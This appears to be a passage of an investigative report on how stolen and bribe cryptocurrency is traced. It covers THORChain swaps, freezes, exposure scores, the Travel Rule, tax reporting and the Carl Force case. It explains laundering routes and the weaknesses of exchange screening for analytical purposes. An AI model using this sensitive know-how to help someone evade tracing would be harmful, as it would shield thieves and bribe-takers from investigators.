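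The thieves still converted the vast majority of the ether into bitcoin through THORChain between 24 February and 2 March 2025, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). Elliptic later said that laundering 499,000 ether took ten days, that cashing out took months, and that only about 3 percent of the stolen funds were ever frozen, as reported in Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*.

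Federico Paesano of the analytics firm Crystal Intelligence objected to calling this laundering. "So far, there's been no concealment, only conversion," he wrote in a post quoted by Newsio. Investigators could indeed see on the ledger both the ether going into THORChain and the bitcoin coming out. But this did little to help the victim, because nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-held wallet.

A swap also creates a second trail that can mislead an investigator. Segye Ilbo's *바이낸스, 北 해킹 1조대 암호화폐 세탁 연루* reports that ICIJ found about $900 million of the stolen ether ended up in five Binance accounts. Jonathan Reiter, who heads the analytics firm ChainArgos, said only the theft could explain so much trading. It is not clear whether the thieves controlled the accounts, because when someone swaps ether for bitcoin, somebody else receives the ether. An investigator tracing the thieves after a swap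 therefore has to follow the bitcoin.

On 18 April 2026, hackers stole tokens worth 292 million dollars from the bridge of KelpDAO, a decentralised finance project. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that tokens had been destroyed on one blockchain before it released tokens on another. The hackers fed the verifier false data, and the bridge released the tokens with no matching transaction on the other blockchain. The missing match was evidence of this theft, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a missing match is meaningful only if nearly all other transfers can be matched. If a method fails to match a third of ordinary withdrawals, an unmatched withdrawal is no reason for suspicion.

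TRM attributed the theft to TraderTraitor partly because of the money that financed it. It traced some of this money back to 2018, to a bitcoin wallet controlled by Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker whom American prosecutors charged in 2023 with laundering stolen cryptocurrency for North Korea. Other money came from an earlier theft that TRM also blames on TraderTraitor. The source of the money is better evidence than the laundering route, since anyone can use THORChain, but it depends on TRM having labelled the wallets correctly.

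The thieves left about 75 million dollars in ether on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, where a council with emergency powers froze it. They then hurried to convert the rest. TRM says they swapped about 175 million dollars in ether for bitcoin, "mostly" through THORChain, but elsewhere in the same article it says the whole amount went through THORChain. On 21 April, Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) gave the same figure for money still moving through THORChain and two other services. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the thieves set out to convert, but a less certain measure of how much THORChain paid out.

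Bitget, another exchange, lost about 387.5 million dollars on 24 September 2026, according to CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026). Other reports put the loss at about 350 million. The evidence of who stole the money is indirect. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) reports that ZachXBT, an independent investigator, traced money from the Bitget and Binance thefts through THORChain to the same address. The same hackers may have carried out both thefts, but the address could also have belonged to a launderer who serves several groups.

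The Bitget hackers waited until 6 November to start laundering their bitcoin. Over the next 11 days they sent 2,266.68 bitcoin through mixers and CoinJoin transactions, leaving only 34.63 in their known wallets. Analysts could count almost every coin that entered a mixer, but after that, as is usual with mixers, the coins had many possible recipients.

### Following the Binance money

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance by the exchange's estimate, or 6.43 billion by Elliptic's. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor two days later but did not disclose its evidence. Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM had already linked the theft to North Korea through connections on the ledger with earlier hacks. North Korea denies involvement.

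The FBI published 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 Bitcoin addresses and one Solana address. It listed none on Tron, although the hackers had moved about 628 million dollars there. An exchange that relied only on the FBI's list would have missed that money, but an independent analyst known as SomaXBT was already following it.

Tether had frozen 378.7 million USDT on Tron, leaving the hackers with about 249 million dollars. By 1 November they had laundered 242 million of this, and SomaXBT could trace most of it. About 194 million had left Tron, including 48 million through a bridge called Relay and 44 million through THORChain. The analyst counted 2,697 deposits into THORChain and found the 190 addresses that received ether and bitcoin from it, which supports Barraford's claim about how much THORChain reveals. But another 41.7 million, more than a fifth of the money that left Tron, had passed through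 a service called Bitget Wallet, and SomaXBT could not establish where it ended up.

The FBI asked THORChain's operators to block the stolen funds. THORChain had refused similar requests, saying that it has "no admin key" and that no single person or company controls it, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO exploiter launders $80 million worth of ETH, mostly through THORChain*. On 31 October, an accidental double refund triggered an emergency pause, which stopped most swaps for all users, including the hackers. The pause showed that trading can be stopped, but it didn't show that operators can block one user while serving the rest. TRM says that statements by some project members contradict the claim that THORChain can't reject transactions.

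Elliptic published several counts of the stolen money over the following weeks:

| Date | Still in wallets linked to the theft | Frozen or seized | Sent through CoinJoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | $3.11 billion | $2.85 billion | No total given |
| 9 November | About $3 billion | $2.85 billion | About $10 million |
| 20 November | $2.35 billion | $2.85 billion | At least $149 million |
| 26 November | No total given | About $2.85 billion | $342 million |

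The balance for 6 November comes from The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026), and the one for 20 November from The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026). The latest totals come from CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*, which relays a Reuters report, and show that mixing sped up sharply after mid-November. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* gives a CoinJoin total of at least $247 million alongside the wallet balance for 20 November. This conflicts with The Block's $149 million unless Elliptic updated its CoinJoin count after it calculated the balance.

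The figures for THORChain are harder to reconcile. CoinGape reported that on 17 November the hackers moved 74,880 ether, worth about 136.8 million dollars, and swapped it through THORChain. Three days later, Elliptic counted only about 70 million dollars in swaps, out of 488,000 ether moved. Most of that ether was in new addresses, so CoinGape's figure may include money that had left the original wallet but not yet reached THORChain.

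By 26 November, Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than 600 million dollars of stolen funds had passed through THORChain. Elliptic warned that this figure could include money that had passed through more than once. Some headlines added the 342 million from CoinJoin, which makes the double counting worse because the hackers had been mixing bitcoin within hours of receiving it from THORChain.

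The table also doesn't account for all of the loot. On 6 November about 470 million dollars of the original 6.43 billion was neither frozen nor in wallets linked to the theft, and by 20 November this gap had grown to 1.23 billion. Falling prices may explain part of it. The hackers took 18,270 bitcoin directly from Binance, worth about 1.47 billion dollars at the time, and had not moved it by 20 November. (The Block gives 18,720, probably with two digits transposed.) At about 64,500 dollars per bitcoin, the price implied by Elliptic's CoinJoin figures, those coins were worth roughly 1.18 billion. If Elliptic valued the wallets at current prices, that fall explains about 290 million of the gap. The rest may include mixed coins, fees and money that investigators had lost track of.

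Elliptic believes the hackers had turned very little of the stolen money into cash by 20 November. Its founder, Tom Robinson, noticed that the CoinJoin transactions were increasingly concentrated in certain hours of the day, which may mean that the hackers had passed the money to launderers in China. He cautioned that the timing alone isn't conclusive. Elliptic also rejected speculation that AI agents were laundering the money. By its count, the operation created a new wallet every 30 seconds and made a transaction every 10 seconds, but ordinary automation can do that. Elliptic saw no sign of an AI making decisions.

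### Why some of the money was frozen

| Theft | Sum | Attribution | Main route | Frozen | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | TraderTraitor, by the FBI | Ether to bitcoin through THORChain | About 3 percent | Most funds until their conversion to bitcoin; cashing out took months |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | TraderTraitor, by TRM | Ether to bitcoin, mostly through THORChain | About $75 million | About $175 million at the point of conversion |
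| Bitget, September 2026 | $350 million to $387.5 million | Indirect link to the Binance theft | THORChain, then mixers and CoinJoin | No total published | 34.63 bitcoin in known wallets on 17 November |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion to $6.43 billion | TraderTraitor, by the FBI | Bridges and THORChain, then CoinJoin | About $2.85 billion | $2.35 billion on 20 November |

The frozen share varied widely mainly because of which assets were stolen, and had little to do with how well investigators traced the money. About 44 percent of the funds stolen from Binance were frozen because stablecoins made up 54 percent of them and the issuers acted quickly. The hackers still converted about 786 million dollars in stablecoins before the freeze. According to UA.News, they accepted poor exchange rates and used 60 million USDT as collateral to borrow ether, which no issuer could freeze. At Bybit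 the hackers mainly stole ether, so investigators could follow the money but seldom stop it.

A court order also can't stop whoever holds the keys to a Bitcoin wallet from spending its contents. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order covering up to 6.5 billion dollars. Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case* reports that Binance's lawyers had identified about 26,000 addresses that held stolen assets. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can use the list to block funds. The court also scheduled a hearing for 1 December on returning assets that 18 companies had already frozen. Binance had by then repaid its customers with its own money, not with recovered funds.

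Recovery usually takes much longer than a freeze. In November 2025 the Justice Department was seeking permanent ownership of about 15.1 million USDT that the FBI had seized that March, so that it could return the money to victims. The tokens were connected to four thefts in 2023, in which victims lost about 382 million dollars in total. Returning every seized token would repay about 4 percent of those losses.

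### Brokers and hired workers

The thieves rarely turn the cryptocurrency into cash themselves. TRM says Chinese intermediaries are handling almost all of this stage of the KelpDAO laundering. Elliptic expects the Binance hackers to use over-the-counter brokers, who buy cryptocurrency from clients privately instead of on an exchange's public market. A broker can pay a client in ordinary money and resell the coins later, so tracing the coins may lead to the broker or the next buyer but not to the thief.

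Investigators can sometimes identify the brokers. Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds* reports that the US Treasury had sanctioned Wu Huihui, Cheng Hung Man and Sim Hyon Sop over alleged ties to North Korean hackers. The Treasury has also barred Huione Group, the Cambodian firm whose transfers ICIJ traced, from the US financial system. CoinGeek's *Crypto’s role in pig butchering scams laid bare in new ICIJ report* says the Treasury called Huione "a critical node" for laundering North Korean thefts.

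Exchanges have also caught stolen funds after a mixer had hidden their source. Bloomberg's *Binance Recovers Stolen, Disguised Crypto Loot From Mega Hack* reports that in 2022 Binance froze about 5.8 million dollars in 86 accounts after hackers had sent it through Tornado Cash. This was less than 1 percent of the more than 600 million dollars stolen from the Ronin bridge.

North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. These schemes are closer to insider bribery than the thefts are, because they depend on paying ordinary people to help. In three cases announced by the Justice Department, Americans let foreign workers use their identities and kept company laptops in their homes so the workers seemed to be in the United States. Alexander Travis, then serving in the army, received at least $51,397, while Jason Salazar earned at least $4,500 and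 Audricus Phagnasay at least $3,450.

The employers paid about 1.28 million dollars in salaries through this scheme, most of which went overseas. The payments looked like wages to them because somebody did the work, and a payment record could not reveal that it was not the person they had hired. The Justice Department's account of these three men describes borrowed identities, remote-access software and drug tests that Travis and Salazar took for the workers. It doesn't describe anyone tracing cryptocurrency to the men, so the cases show how small an accomplice's reward can be, but not that analytics would find it.

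In a separate case, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities to such workers, agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, including over $570,000 in ordinary money and cryptocurrency that the authorities had seized from him and his accomplices. Didenko had customers at 40 American companies, which gave investigators many more chances to find him than a single payment to a technician would.

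### What carries over to a 20,000-dollar bribe

A bridge would offer the technician little protection from an investigator who already had the payer's address. If the payer had sent the four payments from Ethereum to Tron through a bridge that publishes identifiers, the investigator could pair each deposit with its payout in minutes, even if the sums were small.

Without identifiers, the technician's payments would be harder to match than a large theft, because many people move about 5,000 dollars at a time and hardly anyone moves 50 million. But it would help that the payer made four payments to the same address. Suppose each deposit has seven possible payouts, one real and six unrelated. The technician's address would be among the candidates for all four deposits. A stranger's address might easily appear once, but it is unlikely to appear all four times.

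The Binance investigators also had help that a bribery investigation would lack. Binance reported the theft and worked with stablecoin issuers to freeze the money. The FBI soon published a list of addresses, and volunteers traced money the list had missed. Exchanges could compare incoming deposits with the growing list. Nobody would put the technician's address on such a list, because neither the technician nor the briber would report the payment.

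Attributing a bribe would be harder too. TRM could connect the KelpDAO theft with earlier ones because North Korean hackers have stolen money repeatedly and used some of it to finance new attacks. Somebody who bribes one employee once leaves no such history. Naming TraderTraitor may be enough for a government to impose sanctions, but an employer needs to know which employee received the money.

Investigators might also lose track of the payment. The 41.7 million dollars that SomaXBT could not follow equals more than 2,000 bribes of 20,000 dollars, and it disappeared during the most closely watched theft in the industry's history. A briber could use a similarly complicated route, since software can create wallets and move funds without much human work. But the Binance hackers lost about 12 percent of the money they moved from Tron through THORChain to fees and unfavourable prices, and such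 a loss might matter more to someone spending their own money.

If police suspected the technician before the payer, they would have to trace the payments backwards, from the payout on Tron to the deposit on another blockchain. The method in *Track and Trace* works in both directions. It might lead them to a wallet whose owner had bought USDT from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, and the exchange could then name the payer. If the payment had come through an instant exchange, police might need that company's records to connect the deposit to the payout, and the company might not have kept them.

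## Does cashing out identify the recipient?

The recipient will often want to turn the payment into ordinary money, whichever blockchain it ends up on. Regulated exchanges know their customers' names, so Perianne Boring expects this step to expose criminals. The technician's exchange would have a name for the 12,000 USDT deposit, but it would examine the deposit only if something looked wrong, and police would ask about it only if they already had an address or a suspect.

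### From the deposit to the subpoena

Before the technician can trade, an exchange that checks identities collects a name, home address and date of birth. It usually also collects photos of an identity document and the customer's face. It then assigns the account a deposit address, and the technician sends the 12,000 USDT there.

Screening software searches for labels on the wallet that sent the deposit and on the addresses that funded it. It then calculates an exposure score, which measures how much of the money it can trace to labelled illicit sources. The exchange may also compare the deposit with the customer's job, declared income and past trading. If the score or the behaviour exceeds a limit set by the exchange, an analyst gets an alert.

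An exchange can detect suspicious deposits that labels miss by comparing them with the customer's profile. In a French case that FATF describes, an exchange noticed customers receiving money from online casinos, quickly converting it into stablecoins and then withdrawing it as ordinary money to several bank accounts. The gambling did not fit what the exchange knew about the customers, and the conversion into stablecoins had no economic purpose. The exchange reported the transactions to Tracfin, the French agency that collects such reports. FATF gives no outcome, so the case shows that an exchange can become suspicious without a label, but not whether the suspicion was correct.

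The technician's deposit would stand out less. Someone with a steady salary who deposits 12,000 dollars in stablecoins, sells them and withdraws the money might have earned them from freelance work or from selling a car. An analyst can ask where the tokens came from, but the technician can invent an answer that is hard to check.

If the analyst still has doubts, the exchange files a suspicious activity report with the government. In the United States, exchanges must report suspicious transactions of 2,000 dollars or more, so the technician's deposit is large enough. The report is confidential, so the exchange may not warn the customer and the employer never sees it. The government receives millions of these reports, mostly from banks, and police may not read this one until they have another reason to search for the technician's name.

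An investigator who has already traced the payment to the exchange doesn't need such a report and can use a subpoena to obtain the customer's identity document, bank account details, and records of logins and other deposits.

### How an exposure score works

Suppose a wallet receives 2,000 dollars from an address labelled as a thief's, then 8,000 dollars from unlabelled sources. It later sends 5,000 dollars to an exchange. The ledger doesn't show which of the 10,000 dollars moved, so tracing software has to apply a convention.

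| Method | Stolen money in the deposit | Score | Stolen money left in the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| By proportion | 5,000 × 2,000 / 10,000 = $1,000 | 20 percent | $1,000 |
| First in, first out | The $2,000 that arrived first leaves first | 40 percent | $0 |
| Any contact | All $5,000 | 100 percent | $5,000 |

An exchange that reviews every deposit that scores above 25 percent would let this one through under the first method and stop it under the other two.

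Each method has a weakness. Under the proportional method, scores fall as stolen money mixes with other funds, until they are all too low to trigger a review. First-in-first-out, which English courts have applied to mixed bank accounts since 1816, depends on the order of arrival. If the 8,000 clean dollars had come first, the score would be zero. The any-contact method treats all 10,000 dollars as suspect when only 2,000 were stolen, and the suspect total grows with every further payment. An exchange that used it would soon question customers who had never dealt with a thief.

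According to FATF, analytics firms also classify crimes differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Exchanges then set their own limits. Pamela Clegg, who has investigated blockchain transactions for both crypto firms and banks, told ICIJ that exchanges approach monitoring less rigorously than banks do. Regulators expect a bank to prove that it has tested its monitoring system and that the system raises enough alerts to catch dirty money without raising more than its staff can handle.

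Scores also depend on how far back the software looks. Direct exposure counts only money that comes straight from a labelled address. The deposit in the example has no direct exposure because the wallet that sent it has no label. All three scores in the table measure indirect exposure, which includes money that has passed through other wallets. *Binance refutes claims it was a vehicle for $2.35 billion of money laundering* (Knight, 2022) describes a dispute between Binance and Reuters over this distinction. Reuters had reported that at least $2.35 billion in illicit funds had passed through the exchange. Direct exposure is the fairer measure of whom a customer dealt with, but it misses any criminal who moves money through an unlabelled wallet before depositing it.

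If none of the wallet's sources has a label, all three methods give a score of zero. The technician's deposit would probably score zero too, since the payer could have bought the USDT at an ordinary exchange. The score would rise only if analysts later labelled the payer's address and the exchange rechecked old transactions.

### Names that travel with a payment

Exchanges learn more when both sides of a transfer use a regulated company. FATF's "Travel Rule", which extends a rule for bank transfers to cryptocurrency, requires exchanges to collect and keep details of the sender and recipient, and to pass them to the company at the other end. If the payer had sent the 20,000 dollars from an account at one exchange to the technician's account at another, both exchanges should have had both names.

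In a survey that FATF (2026) published in July, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83 percent) said they had passed the rule into law, up from 73 percent a year earlier. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding against any company over the rule or taken any other supervisory action. (FATF calls this "almost half" in its summary, but it is 60 percent.) FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new to have been enforced. Until more countries enforce the rule, an exchange that follows it may still receive transfers from foreign companies that send no names.

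The rule applies to companies, so it does not cover the technician's four payments, which went from one self-held wallet to another. It has only a limited effect on the later deposit, because no second company is involved that could supply the sender's details. The European Union's version, in force since 30 December 2024, partly fills this gap by requiring the exchange to get the missing details from its own customer, whatever the amount. Above 1,000 euros, the exchange must also assess whether the customer controls the self-held wallet. The American rule applies only to transfers of 3,000 dollars or more and does not require this assessment.

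The European test could be very useful in a bribery case because a deposit alone does not prove that the technician owned the wallet it came from. A friend might have sent the money. If the exchange has a record that the technician demonstrated control of that wallet, an investigator can connect the technician to all four payments, including the 8,000 USDT that never reached the exchange.

### What the tax authorities receive

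American exchanges now report customers' sales to the tax authority, the IRS, on Form 1099-DA. The IRS requires them to report the gross proceeds of sales made since the start of 2025. For certain sales made since the start of 2026, it also requires them to report the basis, which is generally what the customer paid for the asset. The basis requirement covers assets that a customer bought through the exchange and kept there. Because the technician's USDT came from outside the exchange, the form would probably show a sale for $12,000 and no purchase price.

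That blank could prompt the IRS to ask how the technician got the tokens, but it would not show who paid the technician or why. If the technician declared the money as freelance income, the tax return would match the form, and an auditor would have little reason to ask.

American reporting rules leave out some small sales. The Tax Adviser's *Navigating the Form 1099-DA reporting maze* lists, for example, a 600-dollar threshold for sales through companies that process cryptocurrency payments. For most stablecoins, exchanges may choose to report only customers whose sales exceed 10,000 dollars in a year. A missing form therefore does not prove that a customer sold nothing. Congress also overturned a December 2024 rule that would have extended reporting to decentralised finance, and the Treasury and the IRS have since removed it from the federal regulations, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto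 Law Profile*.

Elsewhere, many governments are adopting the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Exchanges report each customer's yearly totals to the tax authority in the exchange's own country, which sends them to the country where the customer lives. The EU has written the framework into a directive known as DAC8. Exchanges in the EU and other early-adopting countries have been collecting the data since 1 January 2026, but governments will not begin to share it until 2027.

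Under the framework, a technician who lived in one country and used an exchange in another could no longer assume that the two governments would not share information. The reports contain totals for each type of cryptocurrency, without individual payments or wallet addresses. A tax inspector might notice that the technician had sold more cryptocurrency than a salary could explain, but would need the exchange's records to find the four payments.

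### Huione's money at Binance and OKX

Huione Group is a fairly easy test of exchange screening because it had published some of its own addresses. On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury labelled Huione a "primary money laundering concern". After that, no large exchange could plausibly regard it as an ordinary customer.

ICIJ found that at least 408 million dollars in USDT flowed from Huione to customer accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025, more than a million a day. Binance had pleaded guilty to money laundering violations in 2023 and was under court-appointed monitors at the time. OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 to operating an illegal money transmitter and received at least 226 million in the five months after its plea. More than 161 million of that arrived after the Treasury's warning.

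The money went to more than 35,000 deposit addresses. Dividing the two totals by that number gives an average of roughly 18,000 dollars per address, close to the technician's bribe. This average is crude because some addresses must have received far more than others. Still, many customers apparently received modest sums from one of the world's best-known suspected launderers, and the deposits continued.

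Binance replied that it has no technical means of blocking incoming deposits. This is true because anyone can send tokens to any address, but an exchange can freeze the money once it arrives. Binance said that it investigates users who deal with Huione and takes appropriate action, but gave no details when ICIJ asked whether it had frozen funds or closed accounts. OKX said it had restricted accounts even before the Treasury's warning and had been closely monitoring one of the three Huione addresses. It paused all dealings with Huione only after the Treasury finalised its blacklisting in October 2025, by which time ICIJ had sent it detailed questions.

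These figures do not prove that the exchanges failed to notice. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so ICIJ could not count how many the two companies filed. Some recipients may also have been innocent.

One smaller case suggests that OKX noticed suspicious accounts but was slow to act. In March 2025, scammers approached Carrissa Weber, a Canadian job seeker, and went on to take more than $25,000 from her. ICIJ easily traced most of the money to two OKX accounts. OKX said it had begun monitoring both more closely in November 2024, months before they received her money, but it didn't freeze them until October 2025, two months after ICIJ asked about them. Weber had reported the theft to the authorities, who told her not to expect the money back, and she heard nothing more.

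### Binance's crime figures

On the day ICIJ published its findings, Binance said that its direct exposure to illicit funds had fallen by at least 96 percent since early 2023, and that only 0.007 percent of its transaction volume in June 2025 moved directly to or from illicit wallets, citing data from Chainalysis.

ICIJ reported that Chainalysis responded that it "did not conduct the analysis" and that Binance appeared to have left out some categories of crime, including money stolen in hacks. TRM Labs, whose data Binance had also used, said its figure of 0.016 percent for the same month left out hacks as well. Binance had claimed the lowest exposure among seven large exchanges, but TRM said its work did not include comparing exchanges. Binance confirmed that it had omitted hacks and ransomware because, it said, data providers define those categories differently. It maintained that its figures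 showed considerable improvement.

Binance's exposure may well have fallen in the categories it counted. But TRM warned that its number might change as more information emerged, which is common for totals covering recent periods. TRM's June figure is also more than twice the one Binance took from Chainalysis, though both cover the same exchange and month.

Neither figure is very informative about bribes. Both count only direct exposure, so the 5,000-dollar deposit in the worked example would add nothing to either. An unlabelled payment to a technician would be part of the 99.99 percent that appears clean.

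Other leaked files suggest that Binance overlooked or tolerated much cruder warning signs. Finance Magnates' *Binance Let $1.7B Flow Through Terror-Linked Accounts, Even After Paying Billions* summarises a Financial Times investigation of 13 suspicious accounts that handled $1.7 billion, $144 million of it after Binance's guilty plea. Some account holders had failed identity checks or logged in from places implausibly far apart. One, who lived in a Venezuelan slum, moved $93 million in four years, which any screening system should have caught. Reporters picked the 13 accounts for their warning signs, so the sample cannot show how often Binance misses them.

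Fortune (2026) reported that Binance's own investigators had found evidence that entities tied to Iran received more than a billion dollars through the exchange. A compliance team can therefore find suspicious transfers without the company stopping them in time.

### The executive whose name Binance knew

Binance was also slow to act on suspicious transfers in the account of an executive who ran part of its Latin American business. The New York Times obtained an internal report and confidential records on the case, and Infobae's *Criptoactivos bajo la lupa por presuntos vínculos de un exejecutivo de Binance* (2026) describes its findings in detail.

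In October and November 2024, the executive received $65,700 in cryptocurrency from a wallet that Tether later blacklisted. In the same months, money moved from his account through a chain of wallets to an account associated with Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In March 2025, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) subpoenaed Binance about a suspicious transaction, and the Department of Homeland Security sent another subpoena in July. Both times, Binance told the agency that the trail led to its own employee.

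Homeland Security suggested that the executive might have let others use his account for activity related to drug trafficking. He told Binance that the transfer the department had asked about was a favour to someone starting a business. Binance kept him on. Its deputy general counsel later told the Times that neither agency had specifically targeted him and that he had been able to explain the transfer.

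In June 2026, an internal investigator, Tim Molcsan-Spidel, came across the account again while examining transactions that the DEA had linked to trafficking. Binance then restricted the account, about 15 months after the first of these subpoenas. Managers still planned to let the executive stay until 30 September because they considered him essential to the business in Latin America. One of the company's lawyers warned that the Justice Department would probably disapprove. Binance dismissed the executive on 19 August, after the matter reached senior management, and its chief legal officer admitted that the dismissal had taken too long.

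The Times found no sign that the executive had been charged with a crime, and the internal report did not establish why he had made the transfers. Much of the evidence against him is that he exchanged money with people who also sent money to traffickers. An innocent person could do so without knowing about those other payments.

This case partly fits what Boring would predict, because the DEA followed a payment to an exchange, sent a subpoena and got a name. Binance was unusually well placed to act because it was both the exchange and the employer. By contrast, the technician's employer would have no access to the account and might never learn that the exchange had answered a subpoena. But the inquiry began with the government's suspicions about drug money. Nothing in Infobae's account suggests that Binance's screening flagged the 65,700 dollars when it arrived, and Tether had not yet blacklisted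 the wallet it came from.

### When the name belongs to somebody else

A subpoena identifies the account holder, who may not be the person who received the money. Police in Minnesota ran into this problem while investigating the theft of more than $1 million from a local man. A private investigator had traced over $500,000 of it to accounts at Binance and other exchanges. Binance responded to a subpoena with its customer files, which the police shared with ICIJ.

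One file listed a woman with an address in a rural Chinese village. More than seven million dollars had passed through her account in a few months. Another listed a 24-year-old from a village in Myanmar where most people cook over wood fires. Two million dollars had passed through her account in nine months, more than a thousand times the country's average annual salary. Neither file recorded where the money came from or what business the customer was in. Erin West, a former prosecutor, thought criminals had opened the accounts in the names of uninvolved people, or that human trafficking victims had opened them under orders.

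The login records and bank withdrawals of such an account may still lead an investigator to the person who used it, and the named holder may know who asked for the documents. But each step takes time, and a request to a foreign bank can take months.

An insider seems less likely than a professional launderer to have a borrowed identity available. The technician needs to cash out only once or twice and may see no danger in using a personal account, especially if nobody has asked questions yet. In that case, the exchange's records would be accurate and easy to obtain. No public study measures how often the named customer is the real recipient, so Boring's claim remains untested on this point.

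### Exits with weaker checks

Recipients can also avoid exchanges that check identity. Some unlicensed brokers buy cryptocurrency privately, and North Korea's hackers have used them. Greytak and Burkhart point to "cash desks" in Hong Kong and elsewhere, which exchange cryptocurrency for banknotes and leave little record of the customer. Other recipients use exchanges in countries with weak supervision, or spend stablecoins directly on goods and services without cashing out.

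Offshore exchanges can also make the records of well-run exchanges less useful. FATF has observed some offshore exchanges posing as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then running their own customers' trades through those accounts. An investigator who subpoenas the licensed exchange gets the account holder's name, but the recipient's name, if anyone recorded it, is in the offshore company's files. Supervisors in more than a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules can in principle require some offshore companies to get a licence, but many struggle to identify who is running such a business.

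Selling to a cash broker can still expose the recipient, because the broker has to sell the cryptocurrency again. In December 2024 British police announced that they had broken up two networks that exchanged cryptocurrency for cash on behalf of drug gangs and other criminals. ICIJ found that a key member of one network had arranged bulk exchanges through an account at Kraken, an American exchange. A wallet belonging to a man in the other had moved at least 40 million dollars directly to and from accounts at Binance. Police who catch such a broker may find messages or account books that name the customers. A technician who sold 12,000 USDT to a broker for cash would leave no bank record, but would be relying on the broker, whom police have good reason to arrest, not to reveal the sale.

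Nobody knows how much money leaves by these routes. FATF tried to measure transfers between self-held wallets but could not produce definitive figures because the data it received from different companies varied too much. In its 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers called it high, but only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed any data on them. Even a reliable total would not show how many recipients of illicit payments never use an identity-checked exchange, since most of these transfers may be lawful.

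## What has exposed insiders paid in cryptocurrency?

The first sign that somebody has paid an insider could come from an exchange, an accomplice, a colleague or a software alert. Court records and official statements show which of these came first in practice. What triggered the inquiry matters most, because the ledger is far more useful to investigators who already have a suspect.

Most of the well-documented cases involve police officers or regulators who dealt with cryptocurrency at work. Some of them stole cryptocurrency but took no bribe. These thefts are still relevant because a thief, like a bribed insider, has cryptocurrency that a salary can't explain and has to turn it into money without attracting attention.

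### Carl Force and the Silk Road payments

Carl Force was a DEA agent for about 15 years. From 2012 he belonged to a Baltimore task force that was trying to identify the operator of Silk Road, a darknet market that accepted only bitcoin. His job was to talk online with the operator, Ross Ulbricht, while posing as a drug smuggler called "Nob". The most detailed account of what Force did is *Criminal Complaint* by Gambaryan (2015), an IRS agent who investigated him.

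Posing as Nob, Force told Ulbricht that he had a corrupt Justice Department employee called Kevin on his payroll. Kevin didn't exist, but in August 2013 Ulbricht paid 525 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000, for Kevin's inside information. The money belonged to the government, since Force had received it as an undercover agent. In his official report, Force wrote that Ulbricht had made no such payment. He also left out the address he had given Ulbricht, which his colleagues could have used to check whether the payment was made.

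A month later, Force used another name, French Maid, that his superiors didn't know about to offer Ulbricht more information. Ulbricht paid 770 bitcoin, about $98,000, for a name that the head of Mt. Gox had supposedly given to the authorities. Force also took cryptocurrency worth about $297,000 from a customer of CoinMKT, a small exchange where he was an investor and acted as compliance officer.

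Force cashed out mainly through the exchange Bitstamp. When he opened an account there in October 2013, he submitted documents for his undercover identity, which Bitstamp rejected as not genuine. He then used his own name. His first withdrawal, about $34,000, went through. After the second, about $96,000, Bitstamp asked for more information, and he sent his résumé and a scan of his badge. Bitstamp paid him again in January.

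In April 2014 Force asked for another $80,000, and Bitstamp noticed that he had logged in through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. The exchange blocked the account and asked him why he had used Tor. He replied that he didn't "particularly want NSA looking over my shoulder", which a manager thought was a strange remark from a government official. Bitstamp reported him to the American authorities on 1 May, and federal prosecutors in San Francisco opened an investigation at about the same time.

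A second company, the payment app Venmo, had already complained about Force. In February it had frozen his account over a suspicious $2,500 transaction. Force sent Venmo an official subpoena, apparently signed with his supervisor's stamp, ordering it to lift the freeze. Instead of complying, Venmo reported him to his superiors. The Justice Department's public corruption prosecutors opened their own inquiry in early May, and the two investigations merged a few days later.

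Bitstamp reacted to the Tor login and Force's odd answers, and Venmo to a misused subpoena. Neither company started from the ledger. The case partly supports Perianne Boring, since a company that knew the customer's name reported him when he cashed out. But Bitstamp reported him almost six months after his first withdrawal. Force's bank received about $518,000 from the exchange in six payments, and the last and largest arrived five days after Bitstamp reported him. Even the first withdrawal was nearly three times the technician's $12,000, and Gambaryan mentions no check on it.

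The ledger then supplied strong proof. Ulbricht's 525 bitcoin had left Silk Road in four payments:

203 + 134 + 61 + 127 = 525

They came together at one address on 1 September 2013 and stayed there until 27 September, when Force deposited exactly 525 bitcoin in an account in his own name at the exchange CampBX. Gambaryan could trace the whole route because the FBI's copy of Silk Road's server recorded the payments leaving, the ledger showed the transfers in between, and CampBX's files named the account holder. He traced the 770 bitcoin to the same account in the same way.

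Other evidence made it harder to blame somebody else. French Maid signed an early message "Carl" and wrote four hours later that the name was really Carla Sophia. Nob and French Maid used the same outdated version of an encryption program. On about 2 May 2014, Force asked Bitstamp to delete his transaction history, but that would not have removed his transfers into the exchange from the public ledger.

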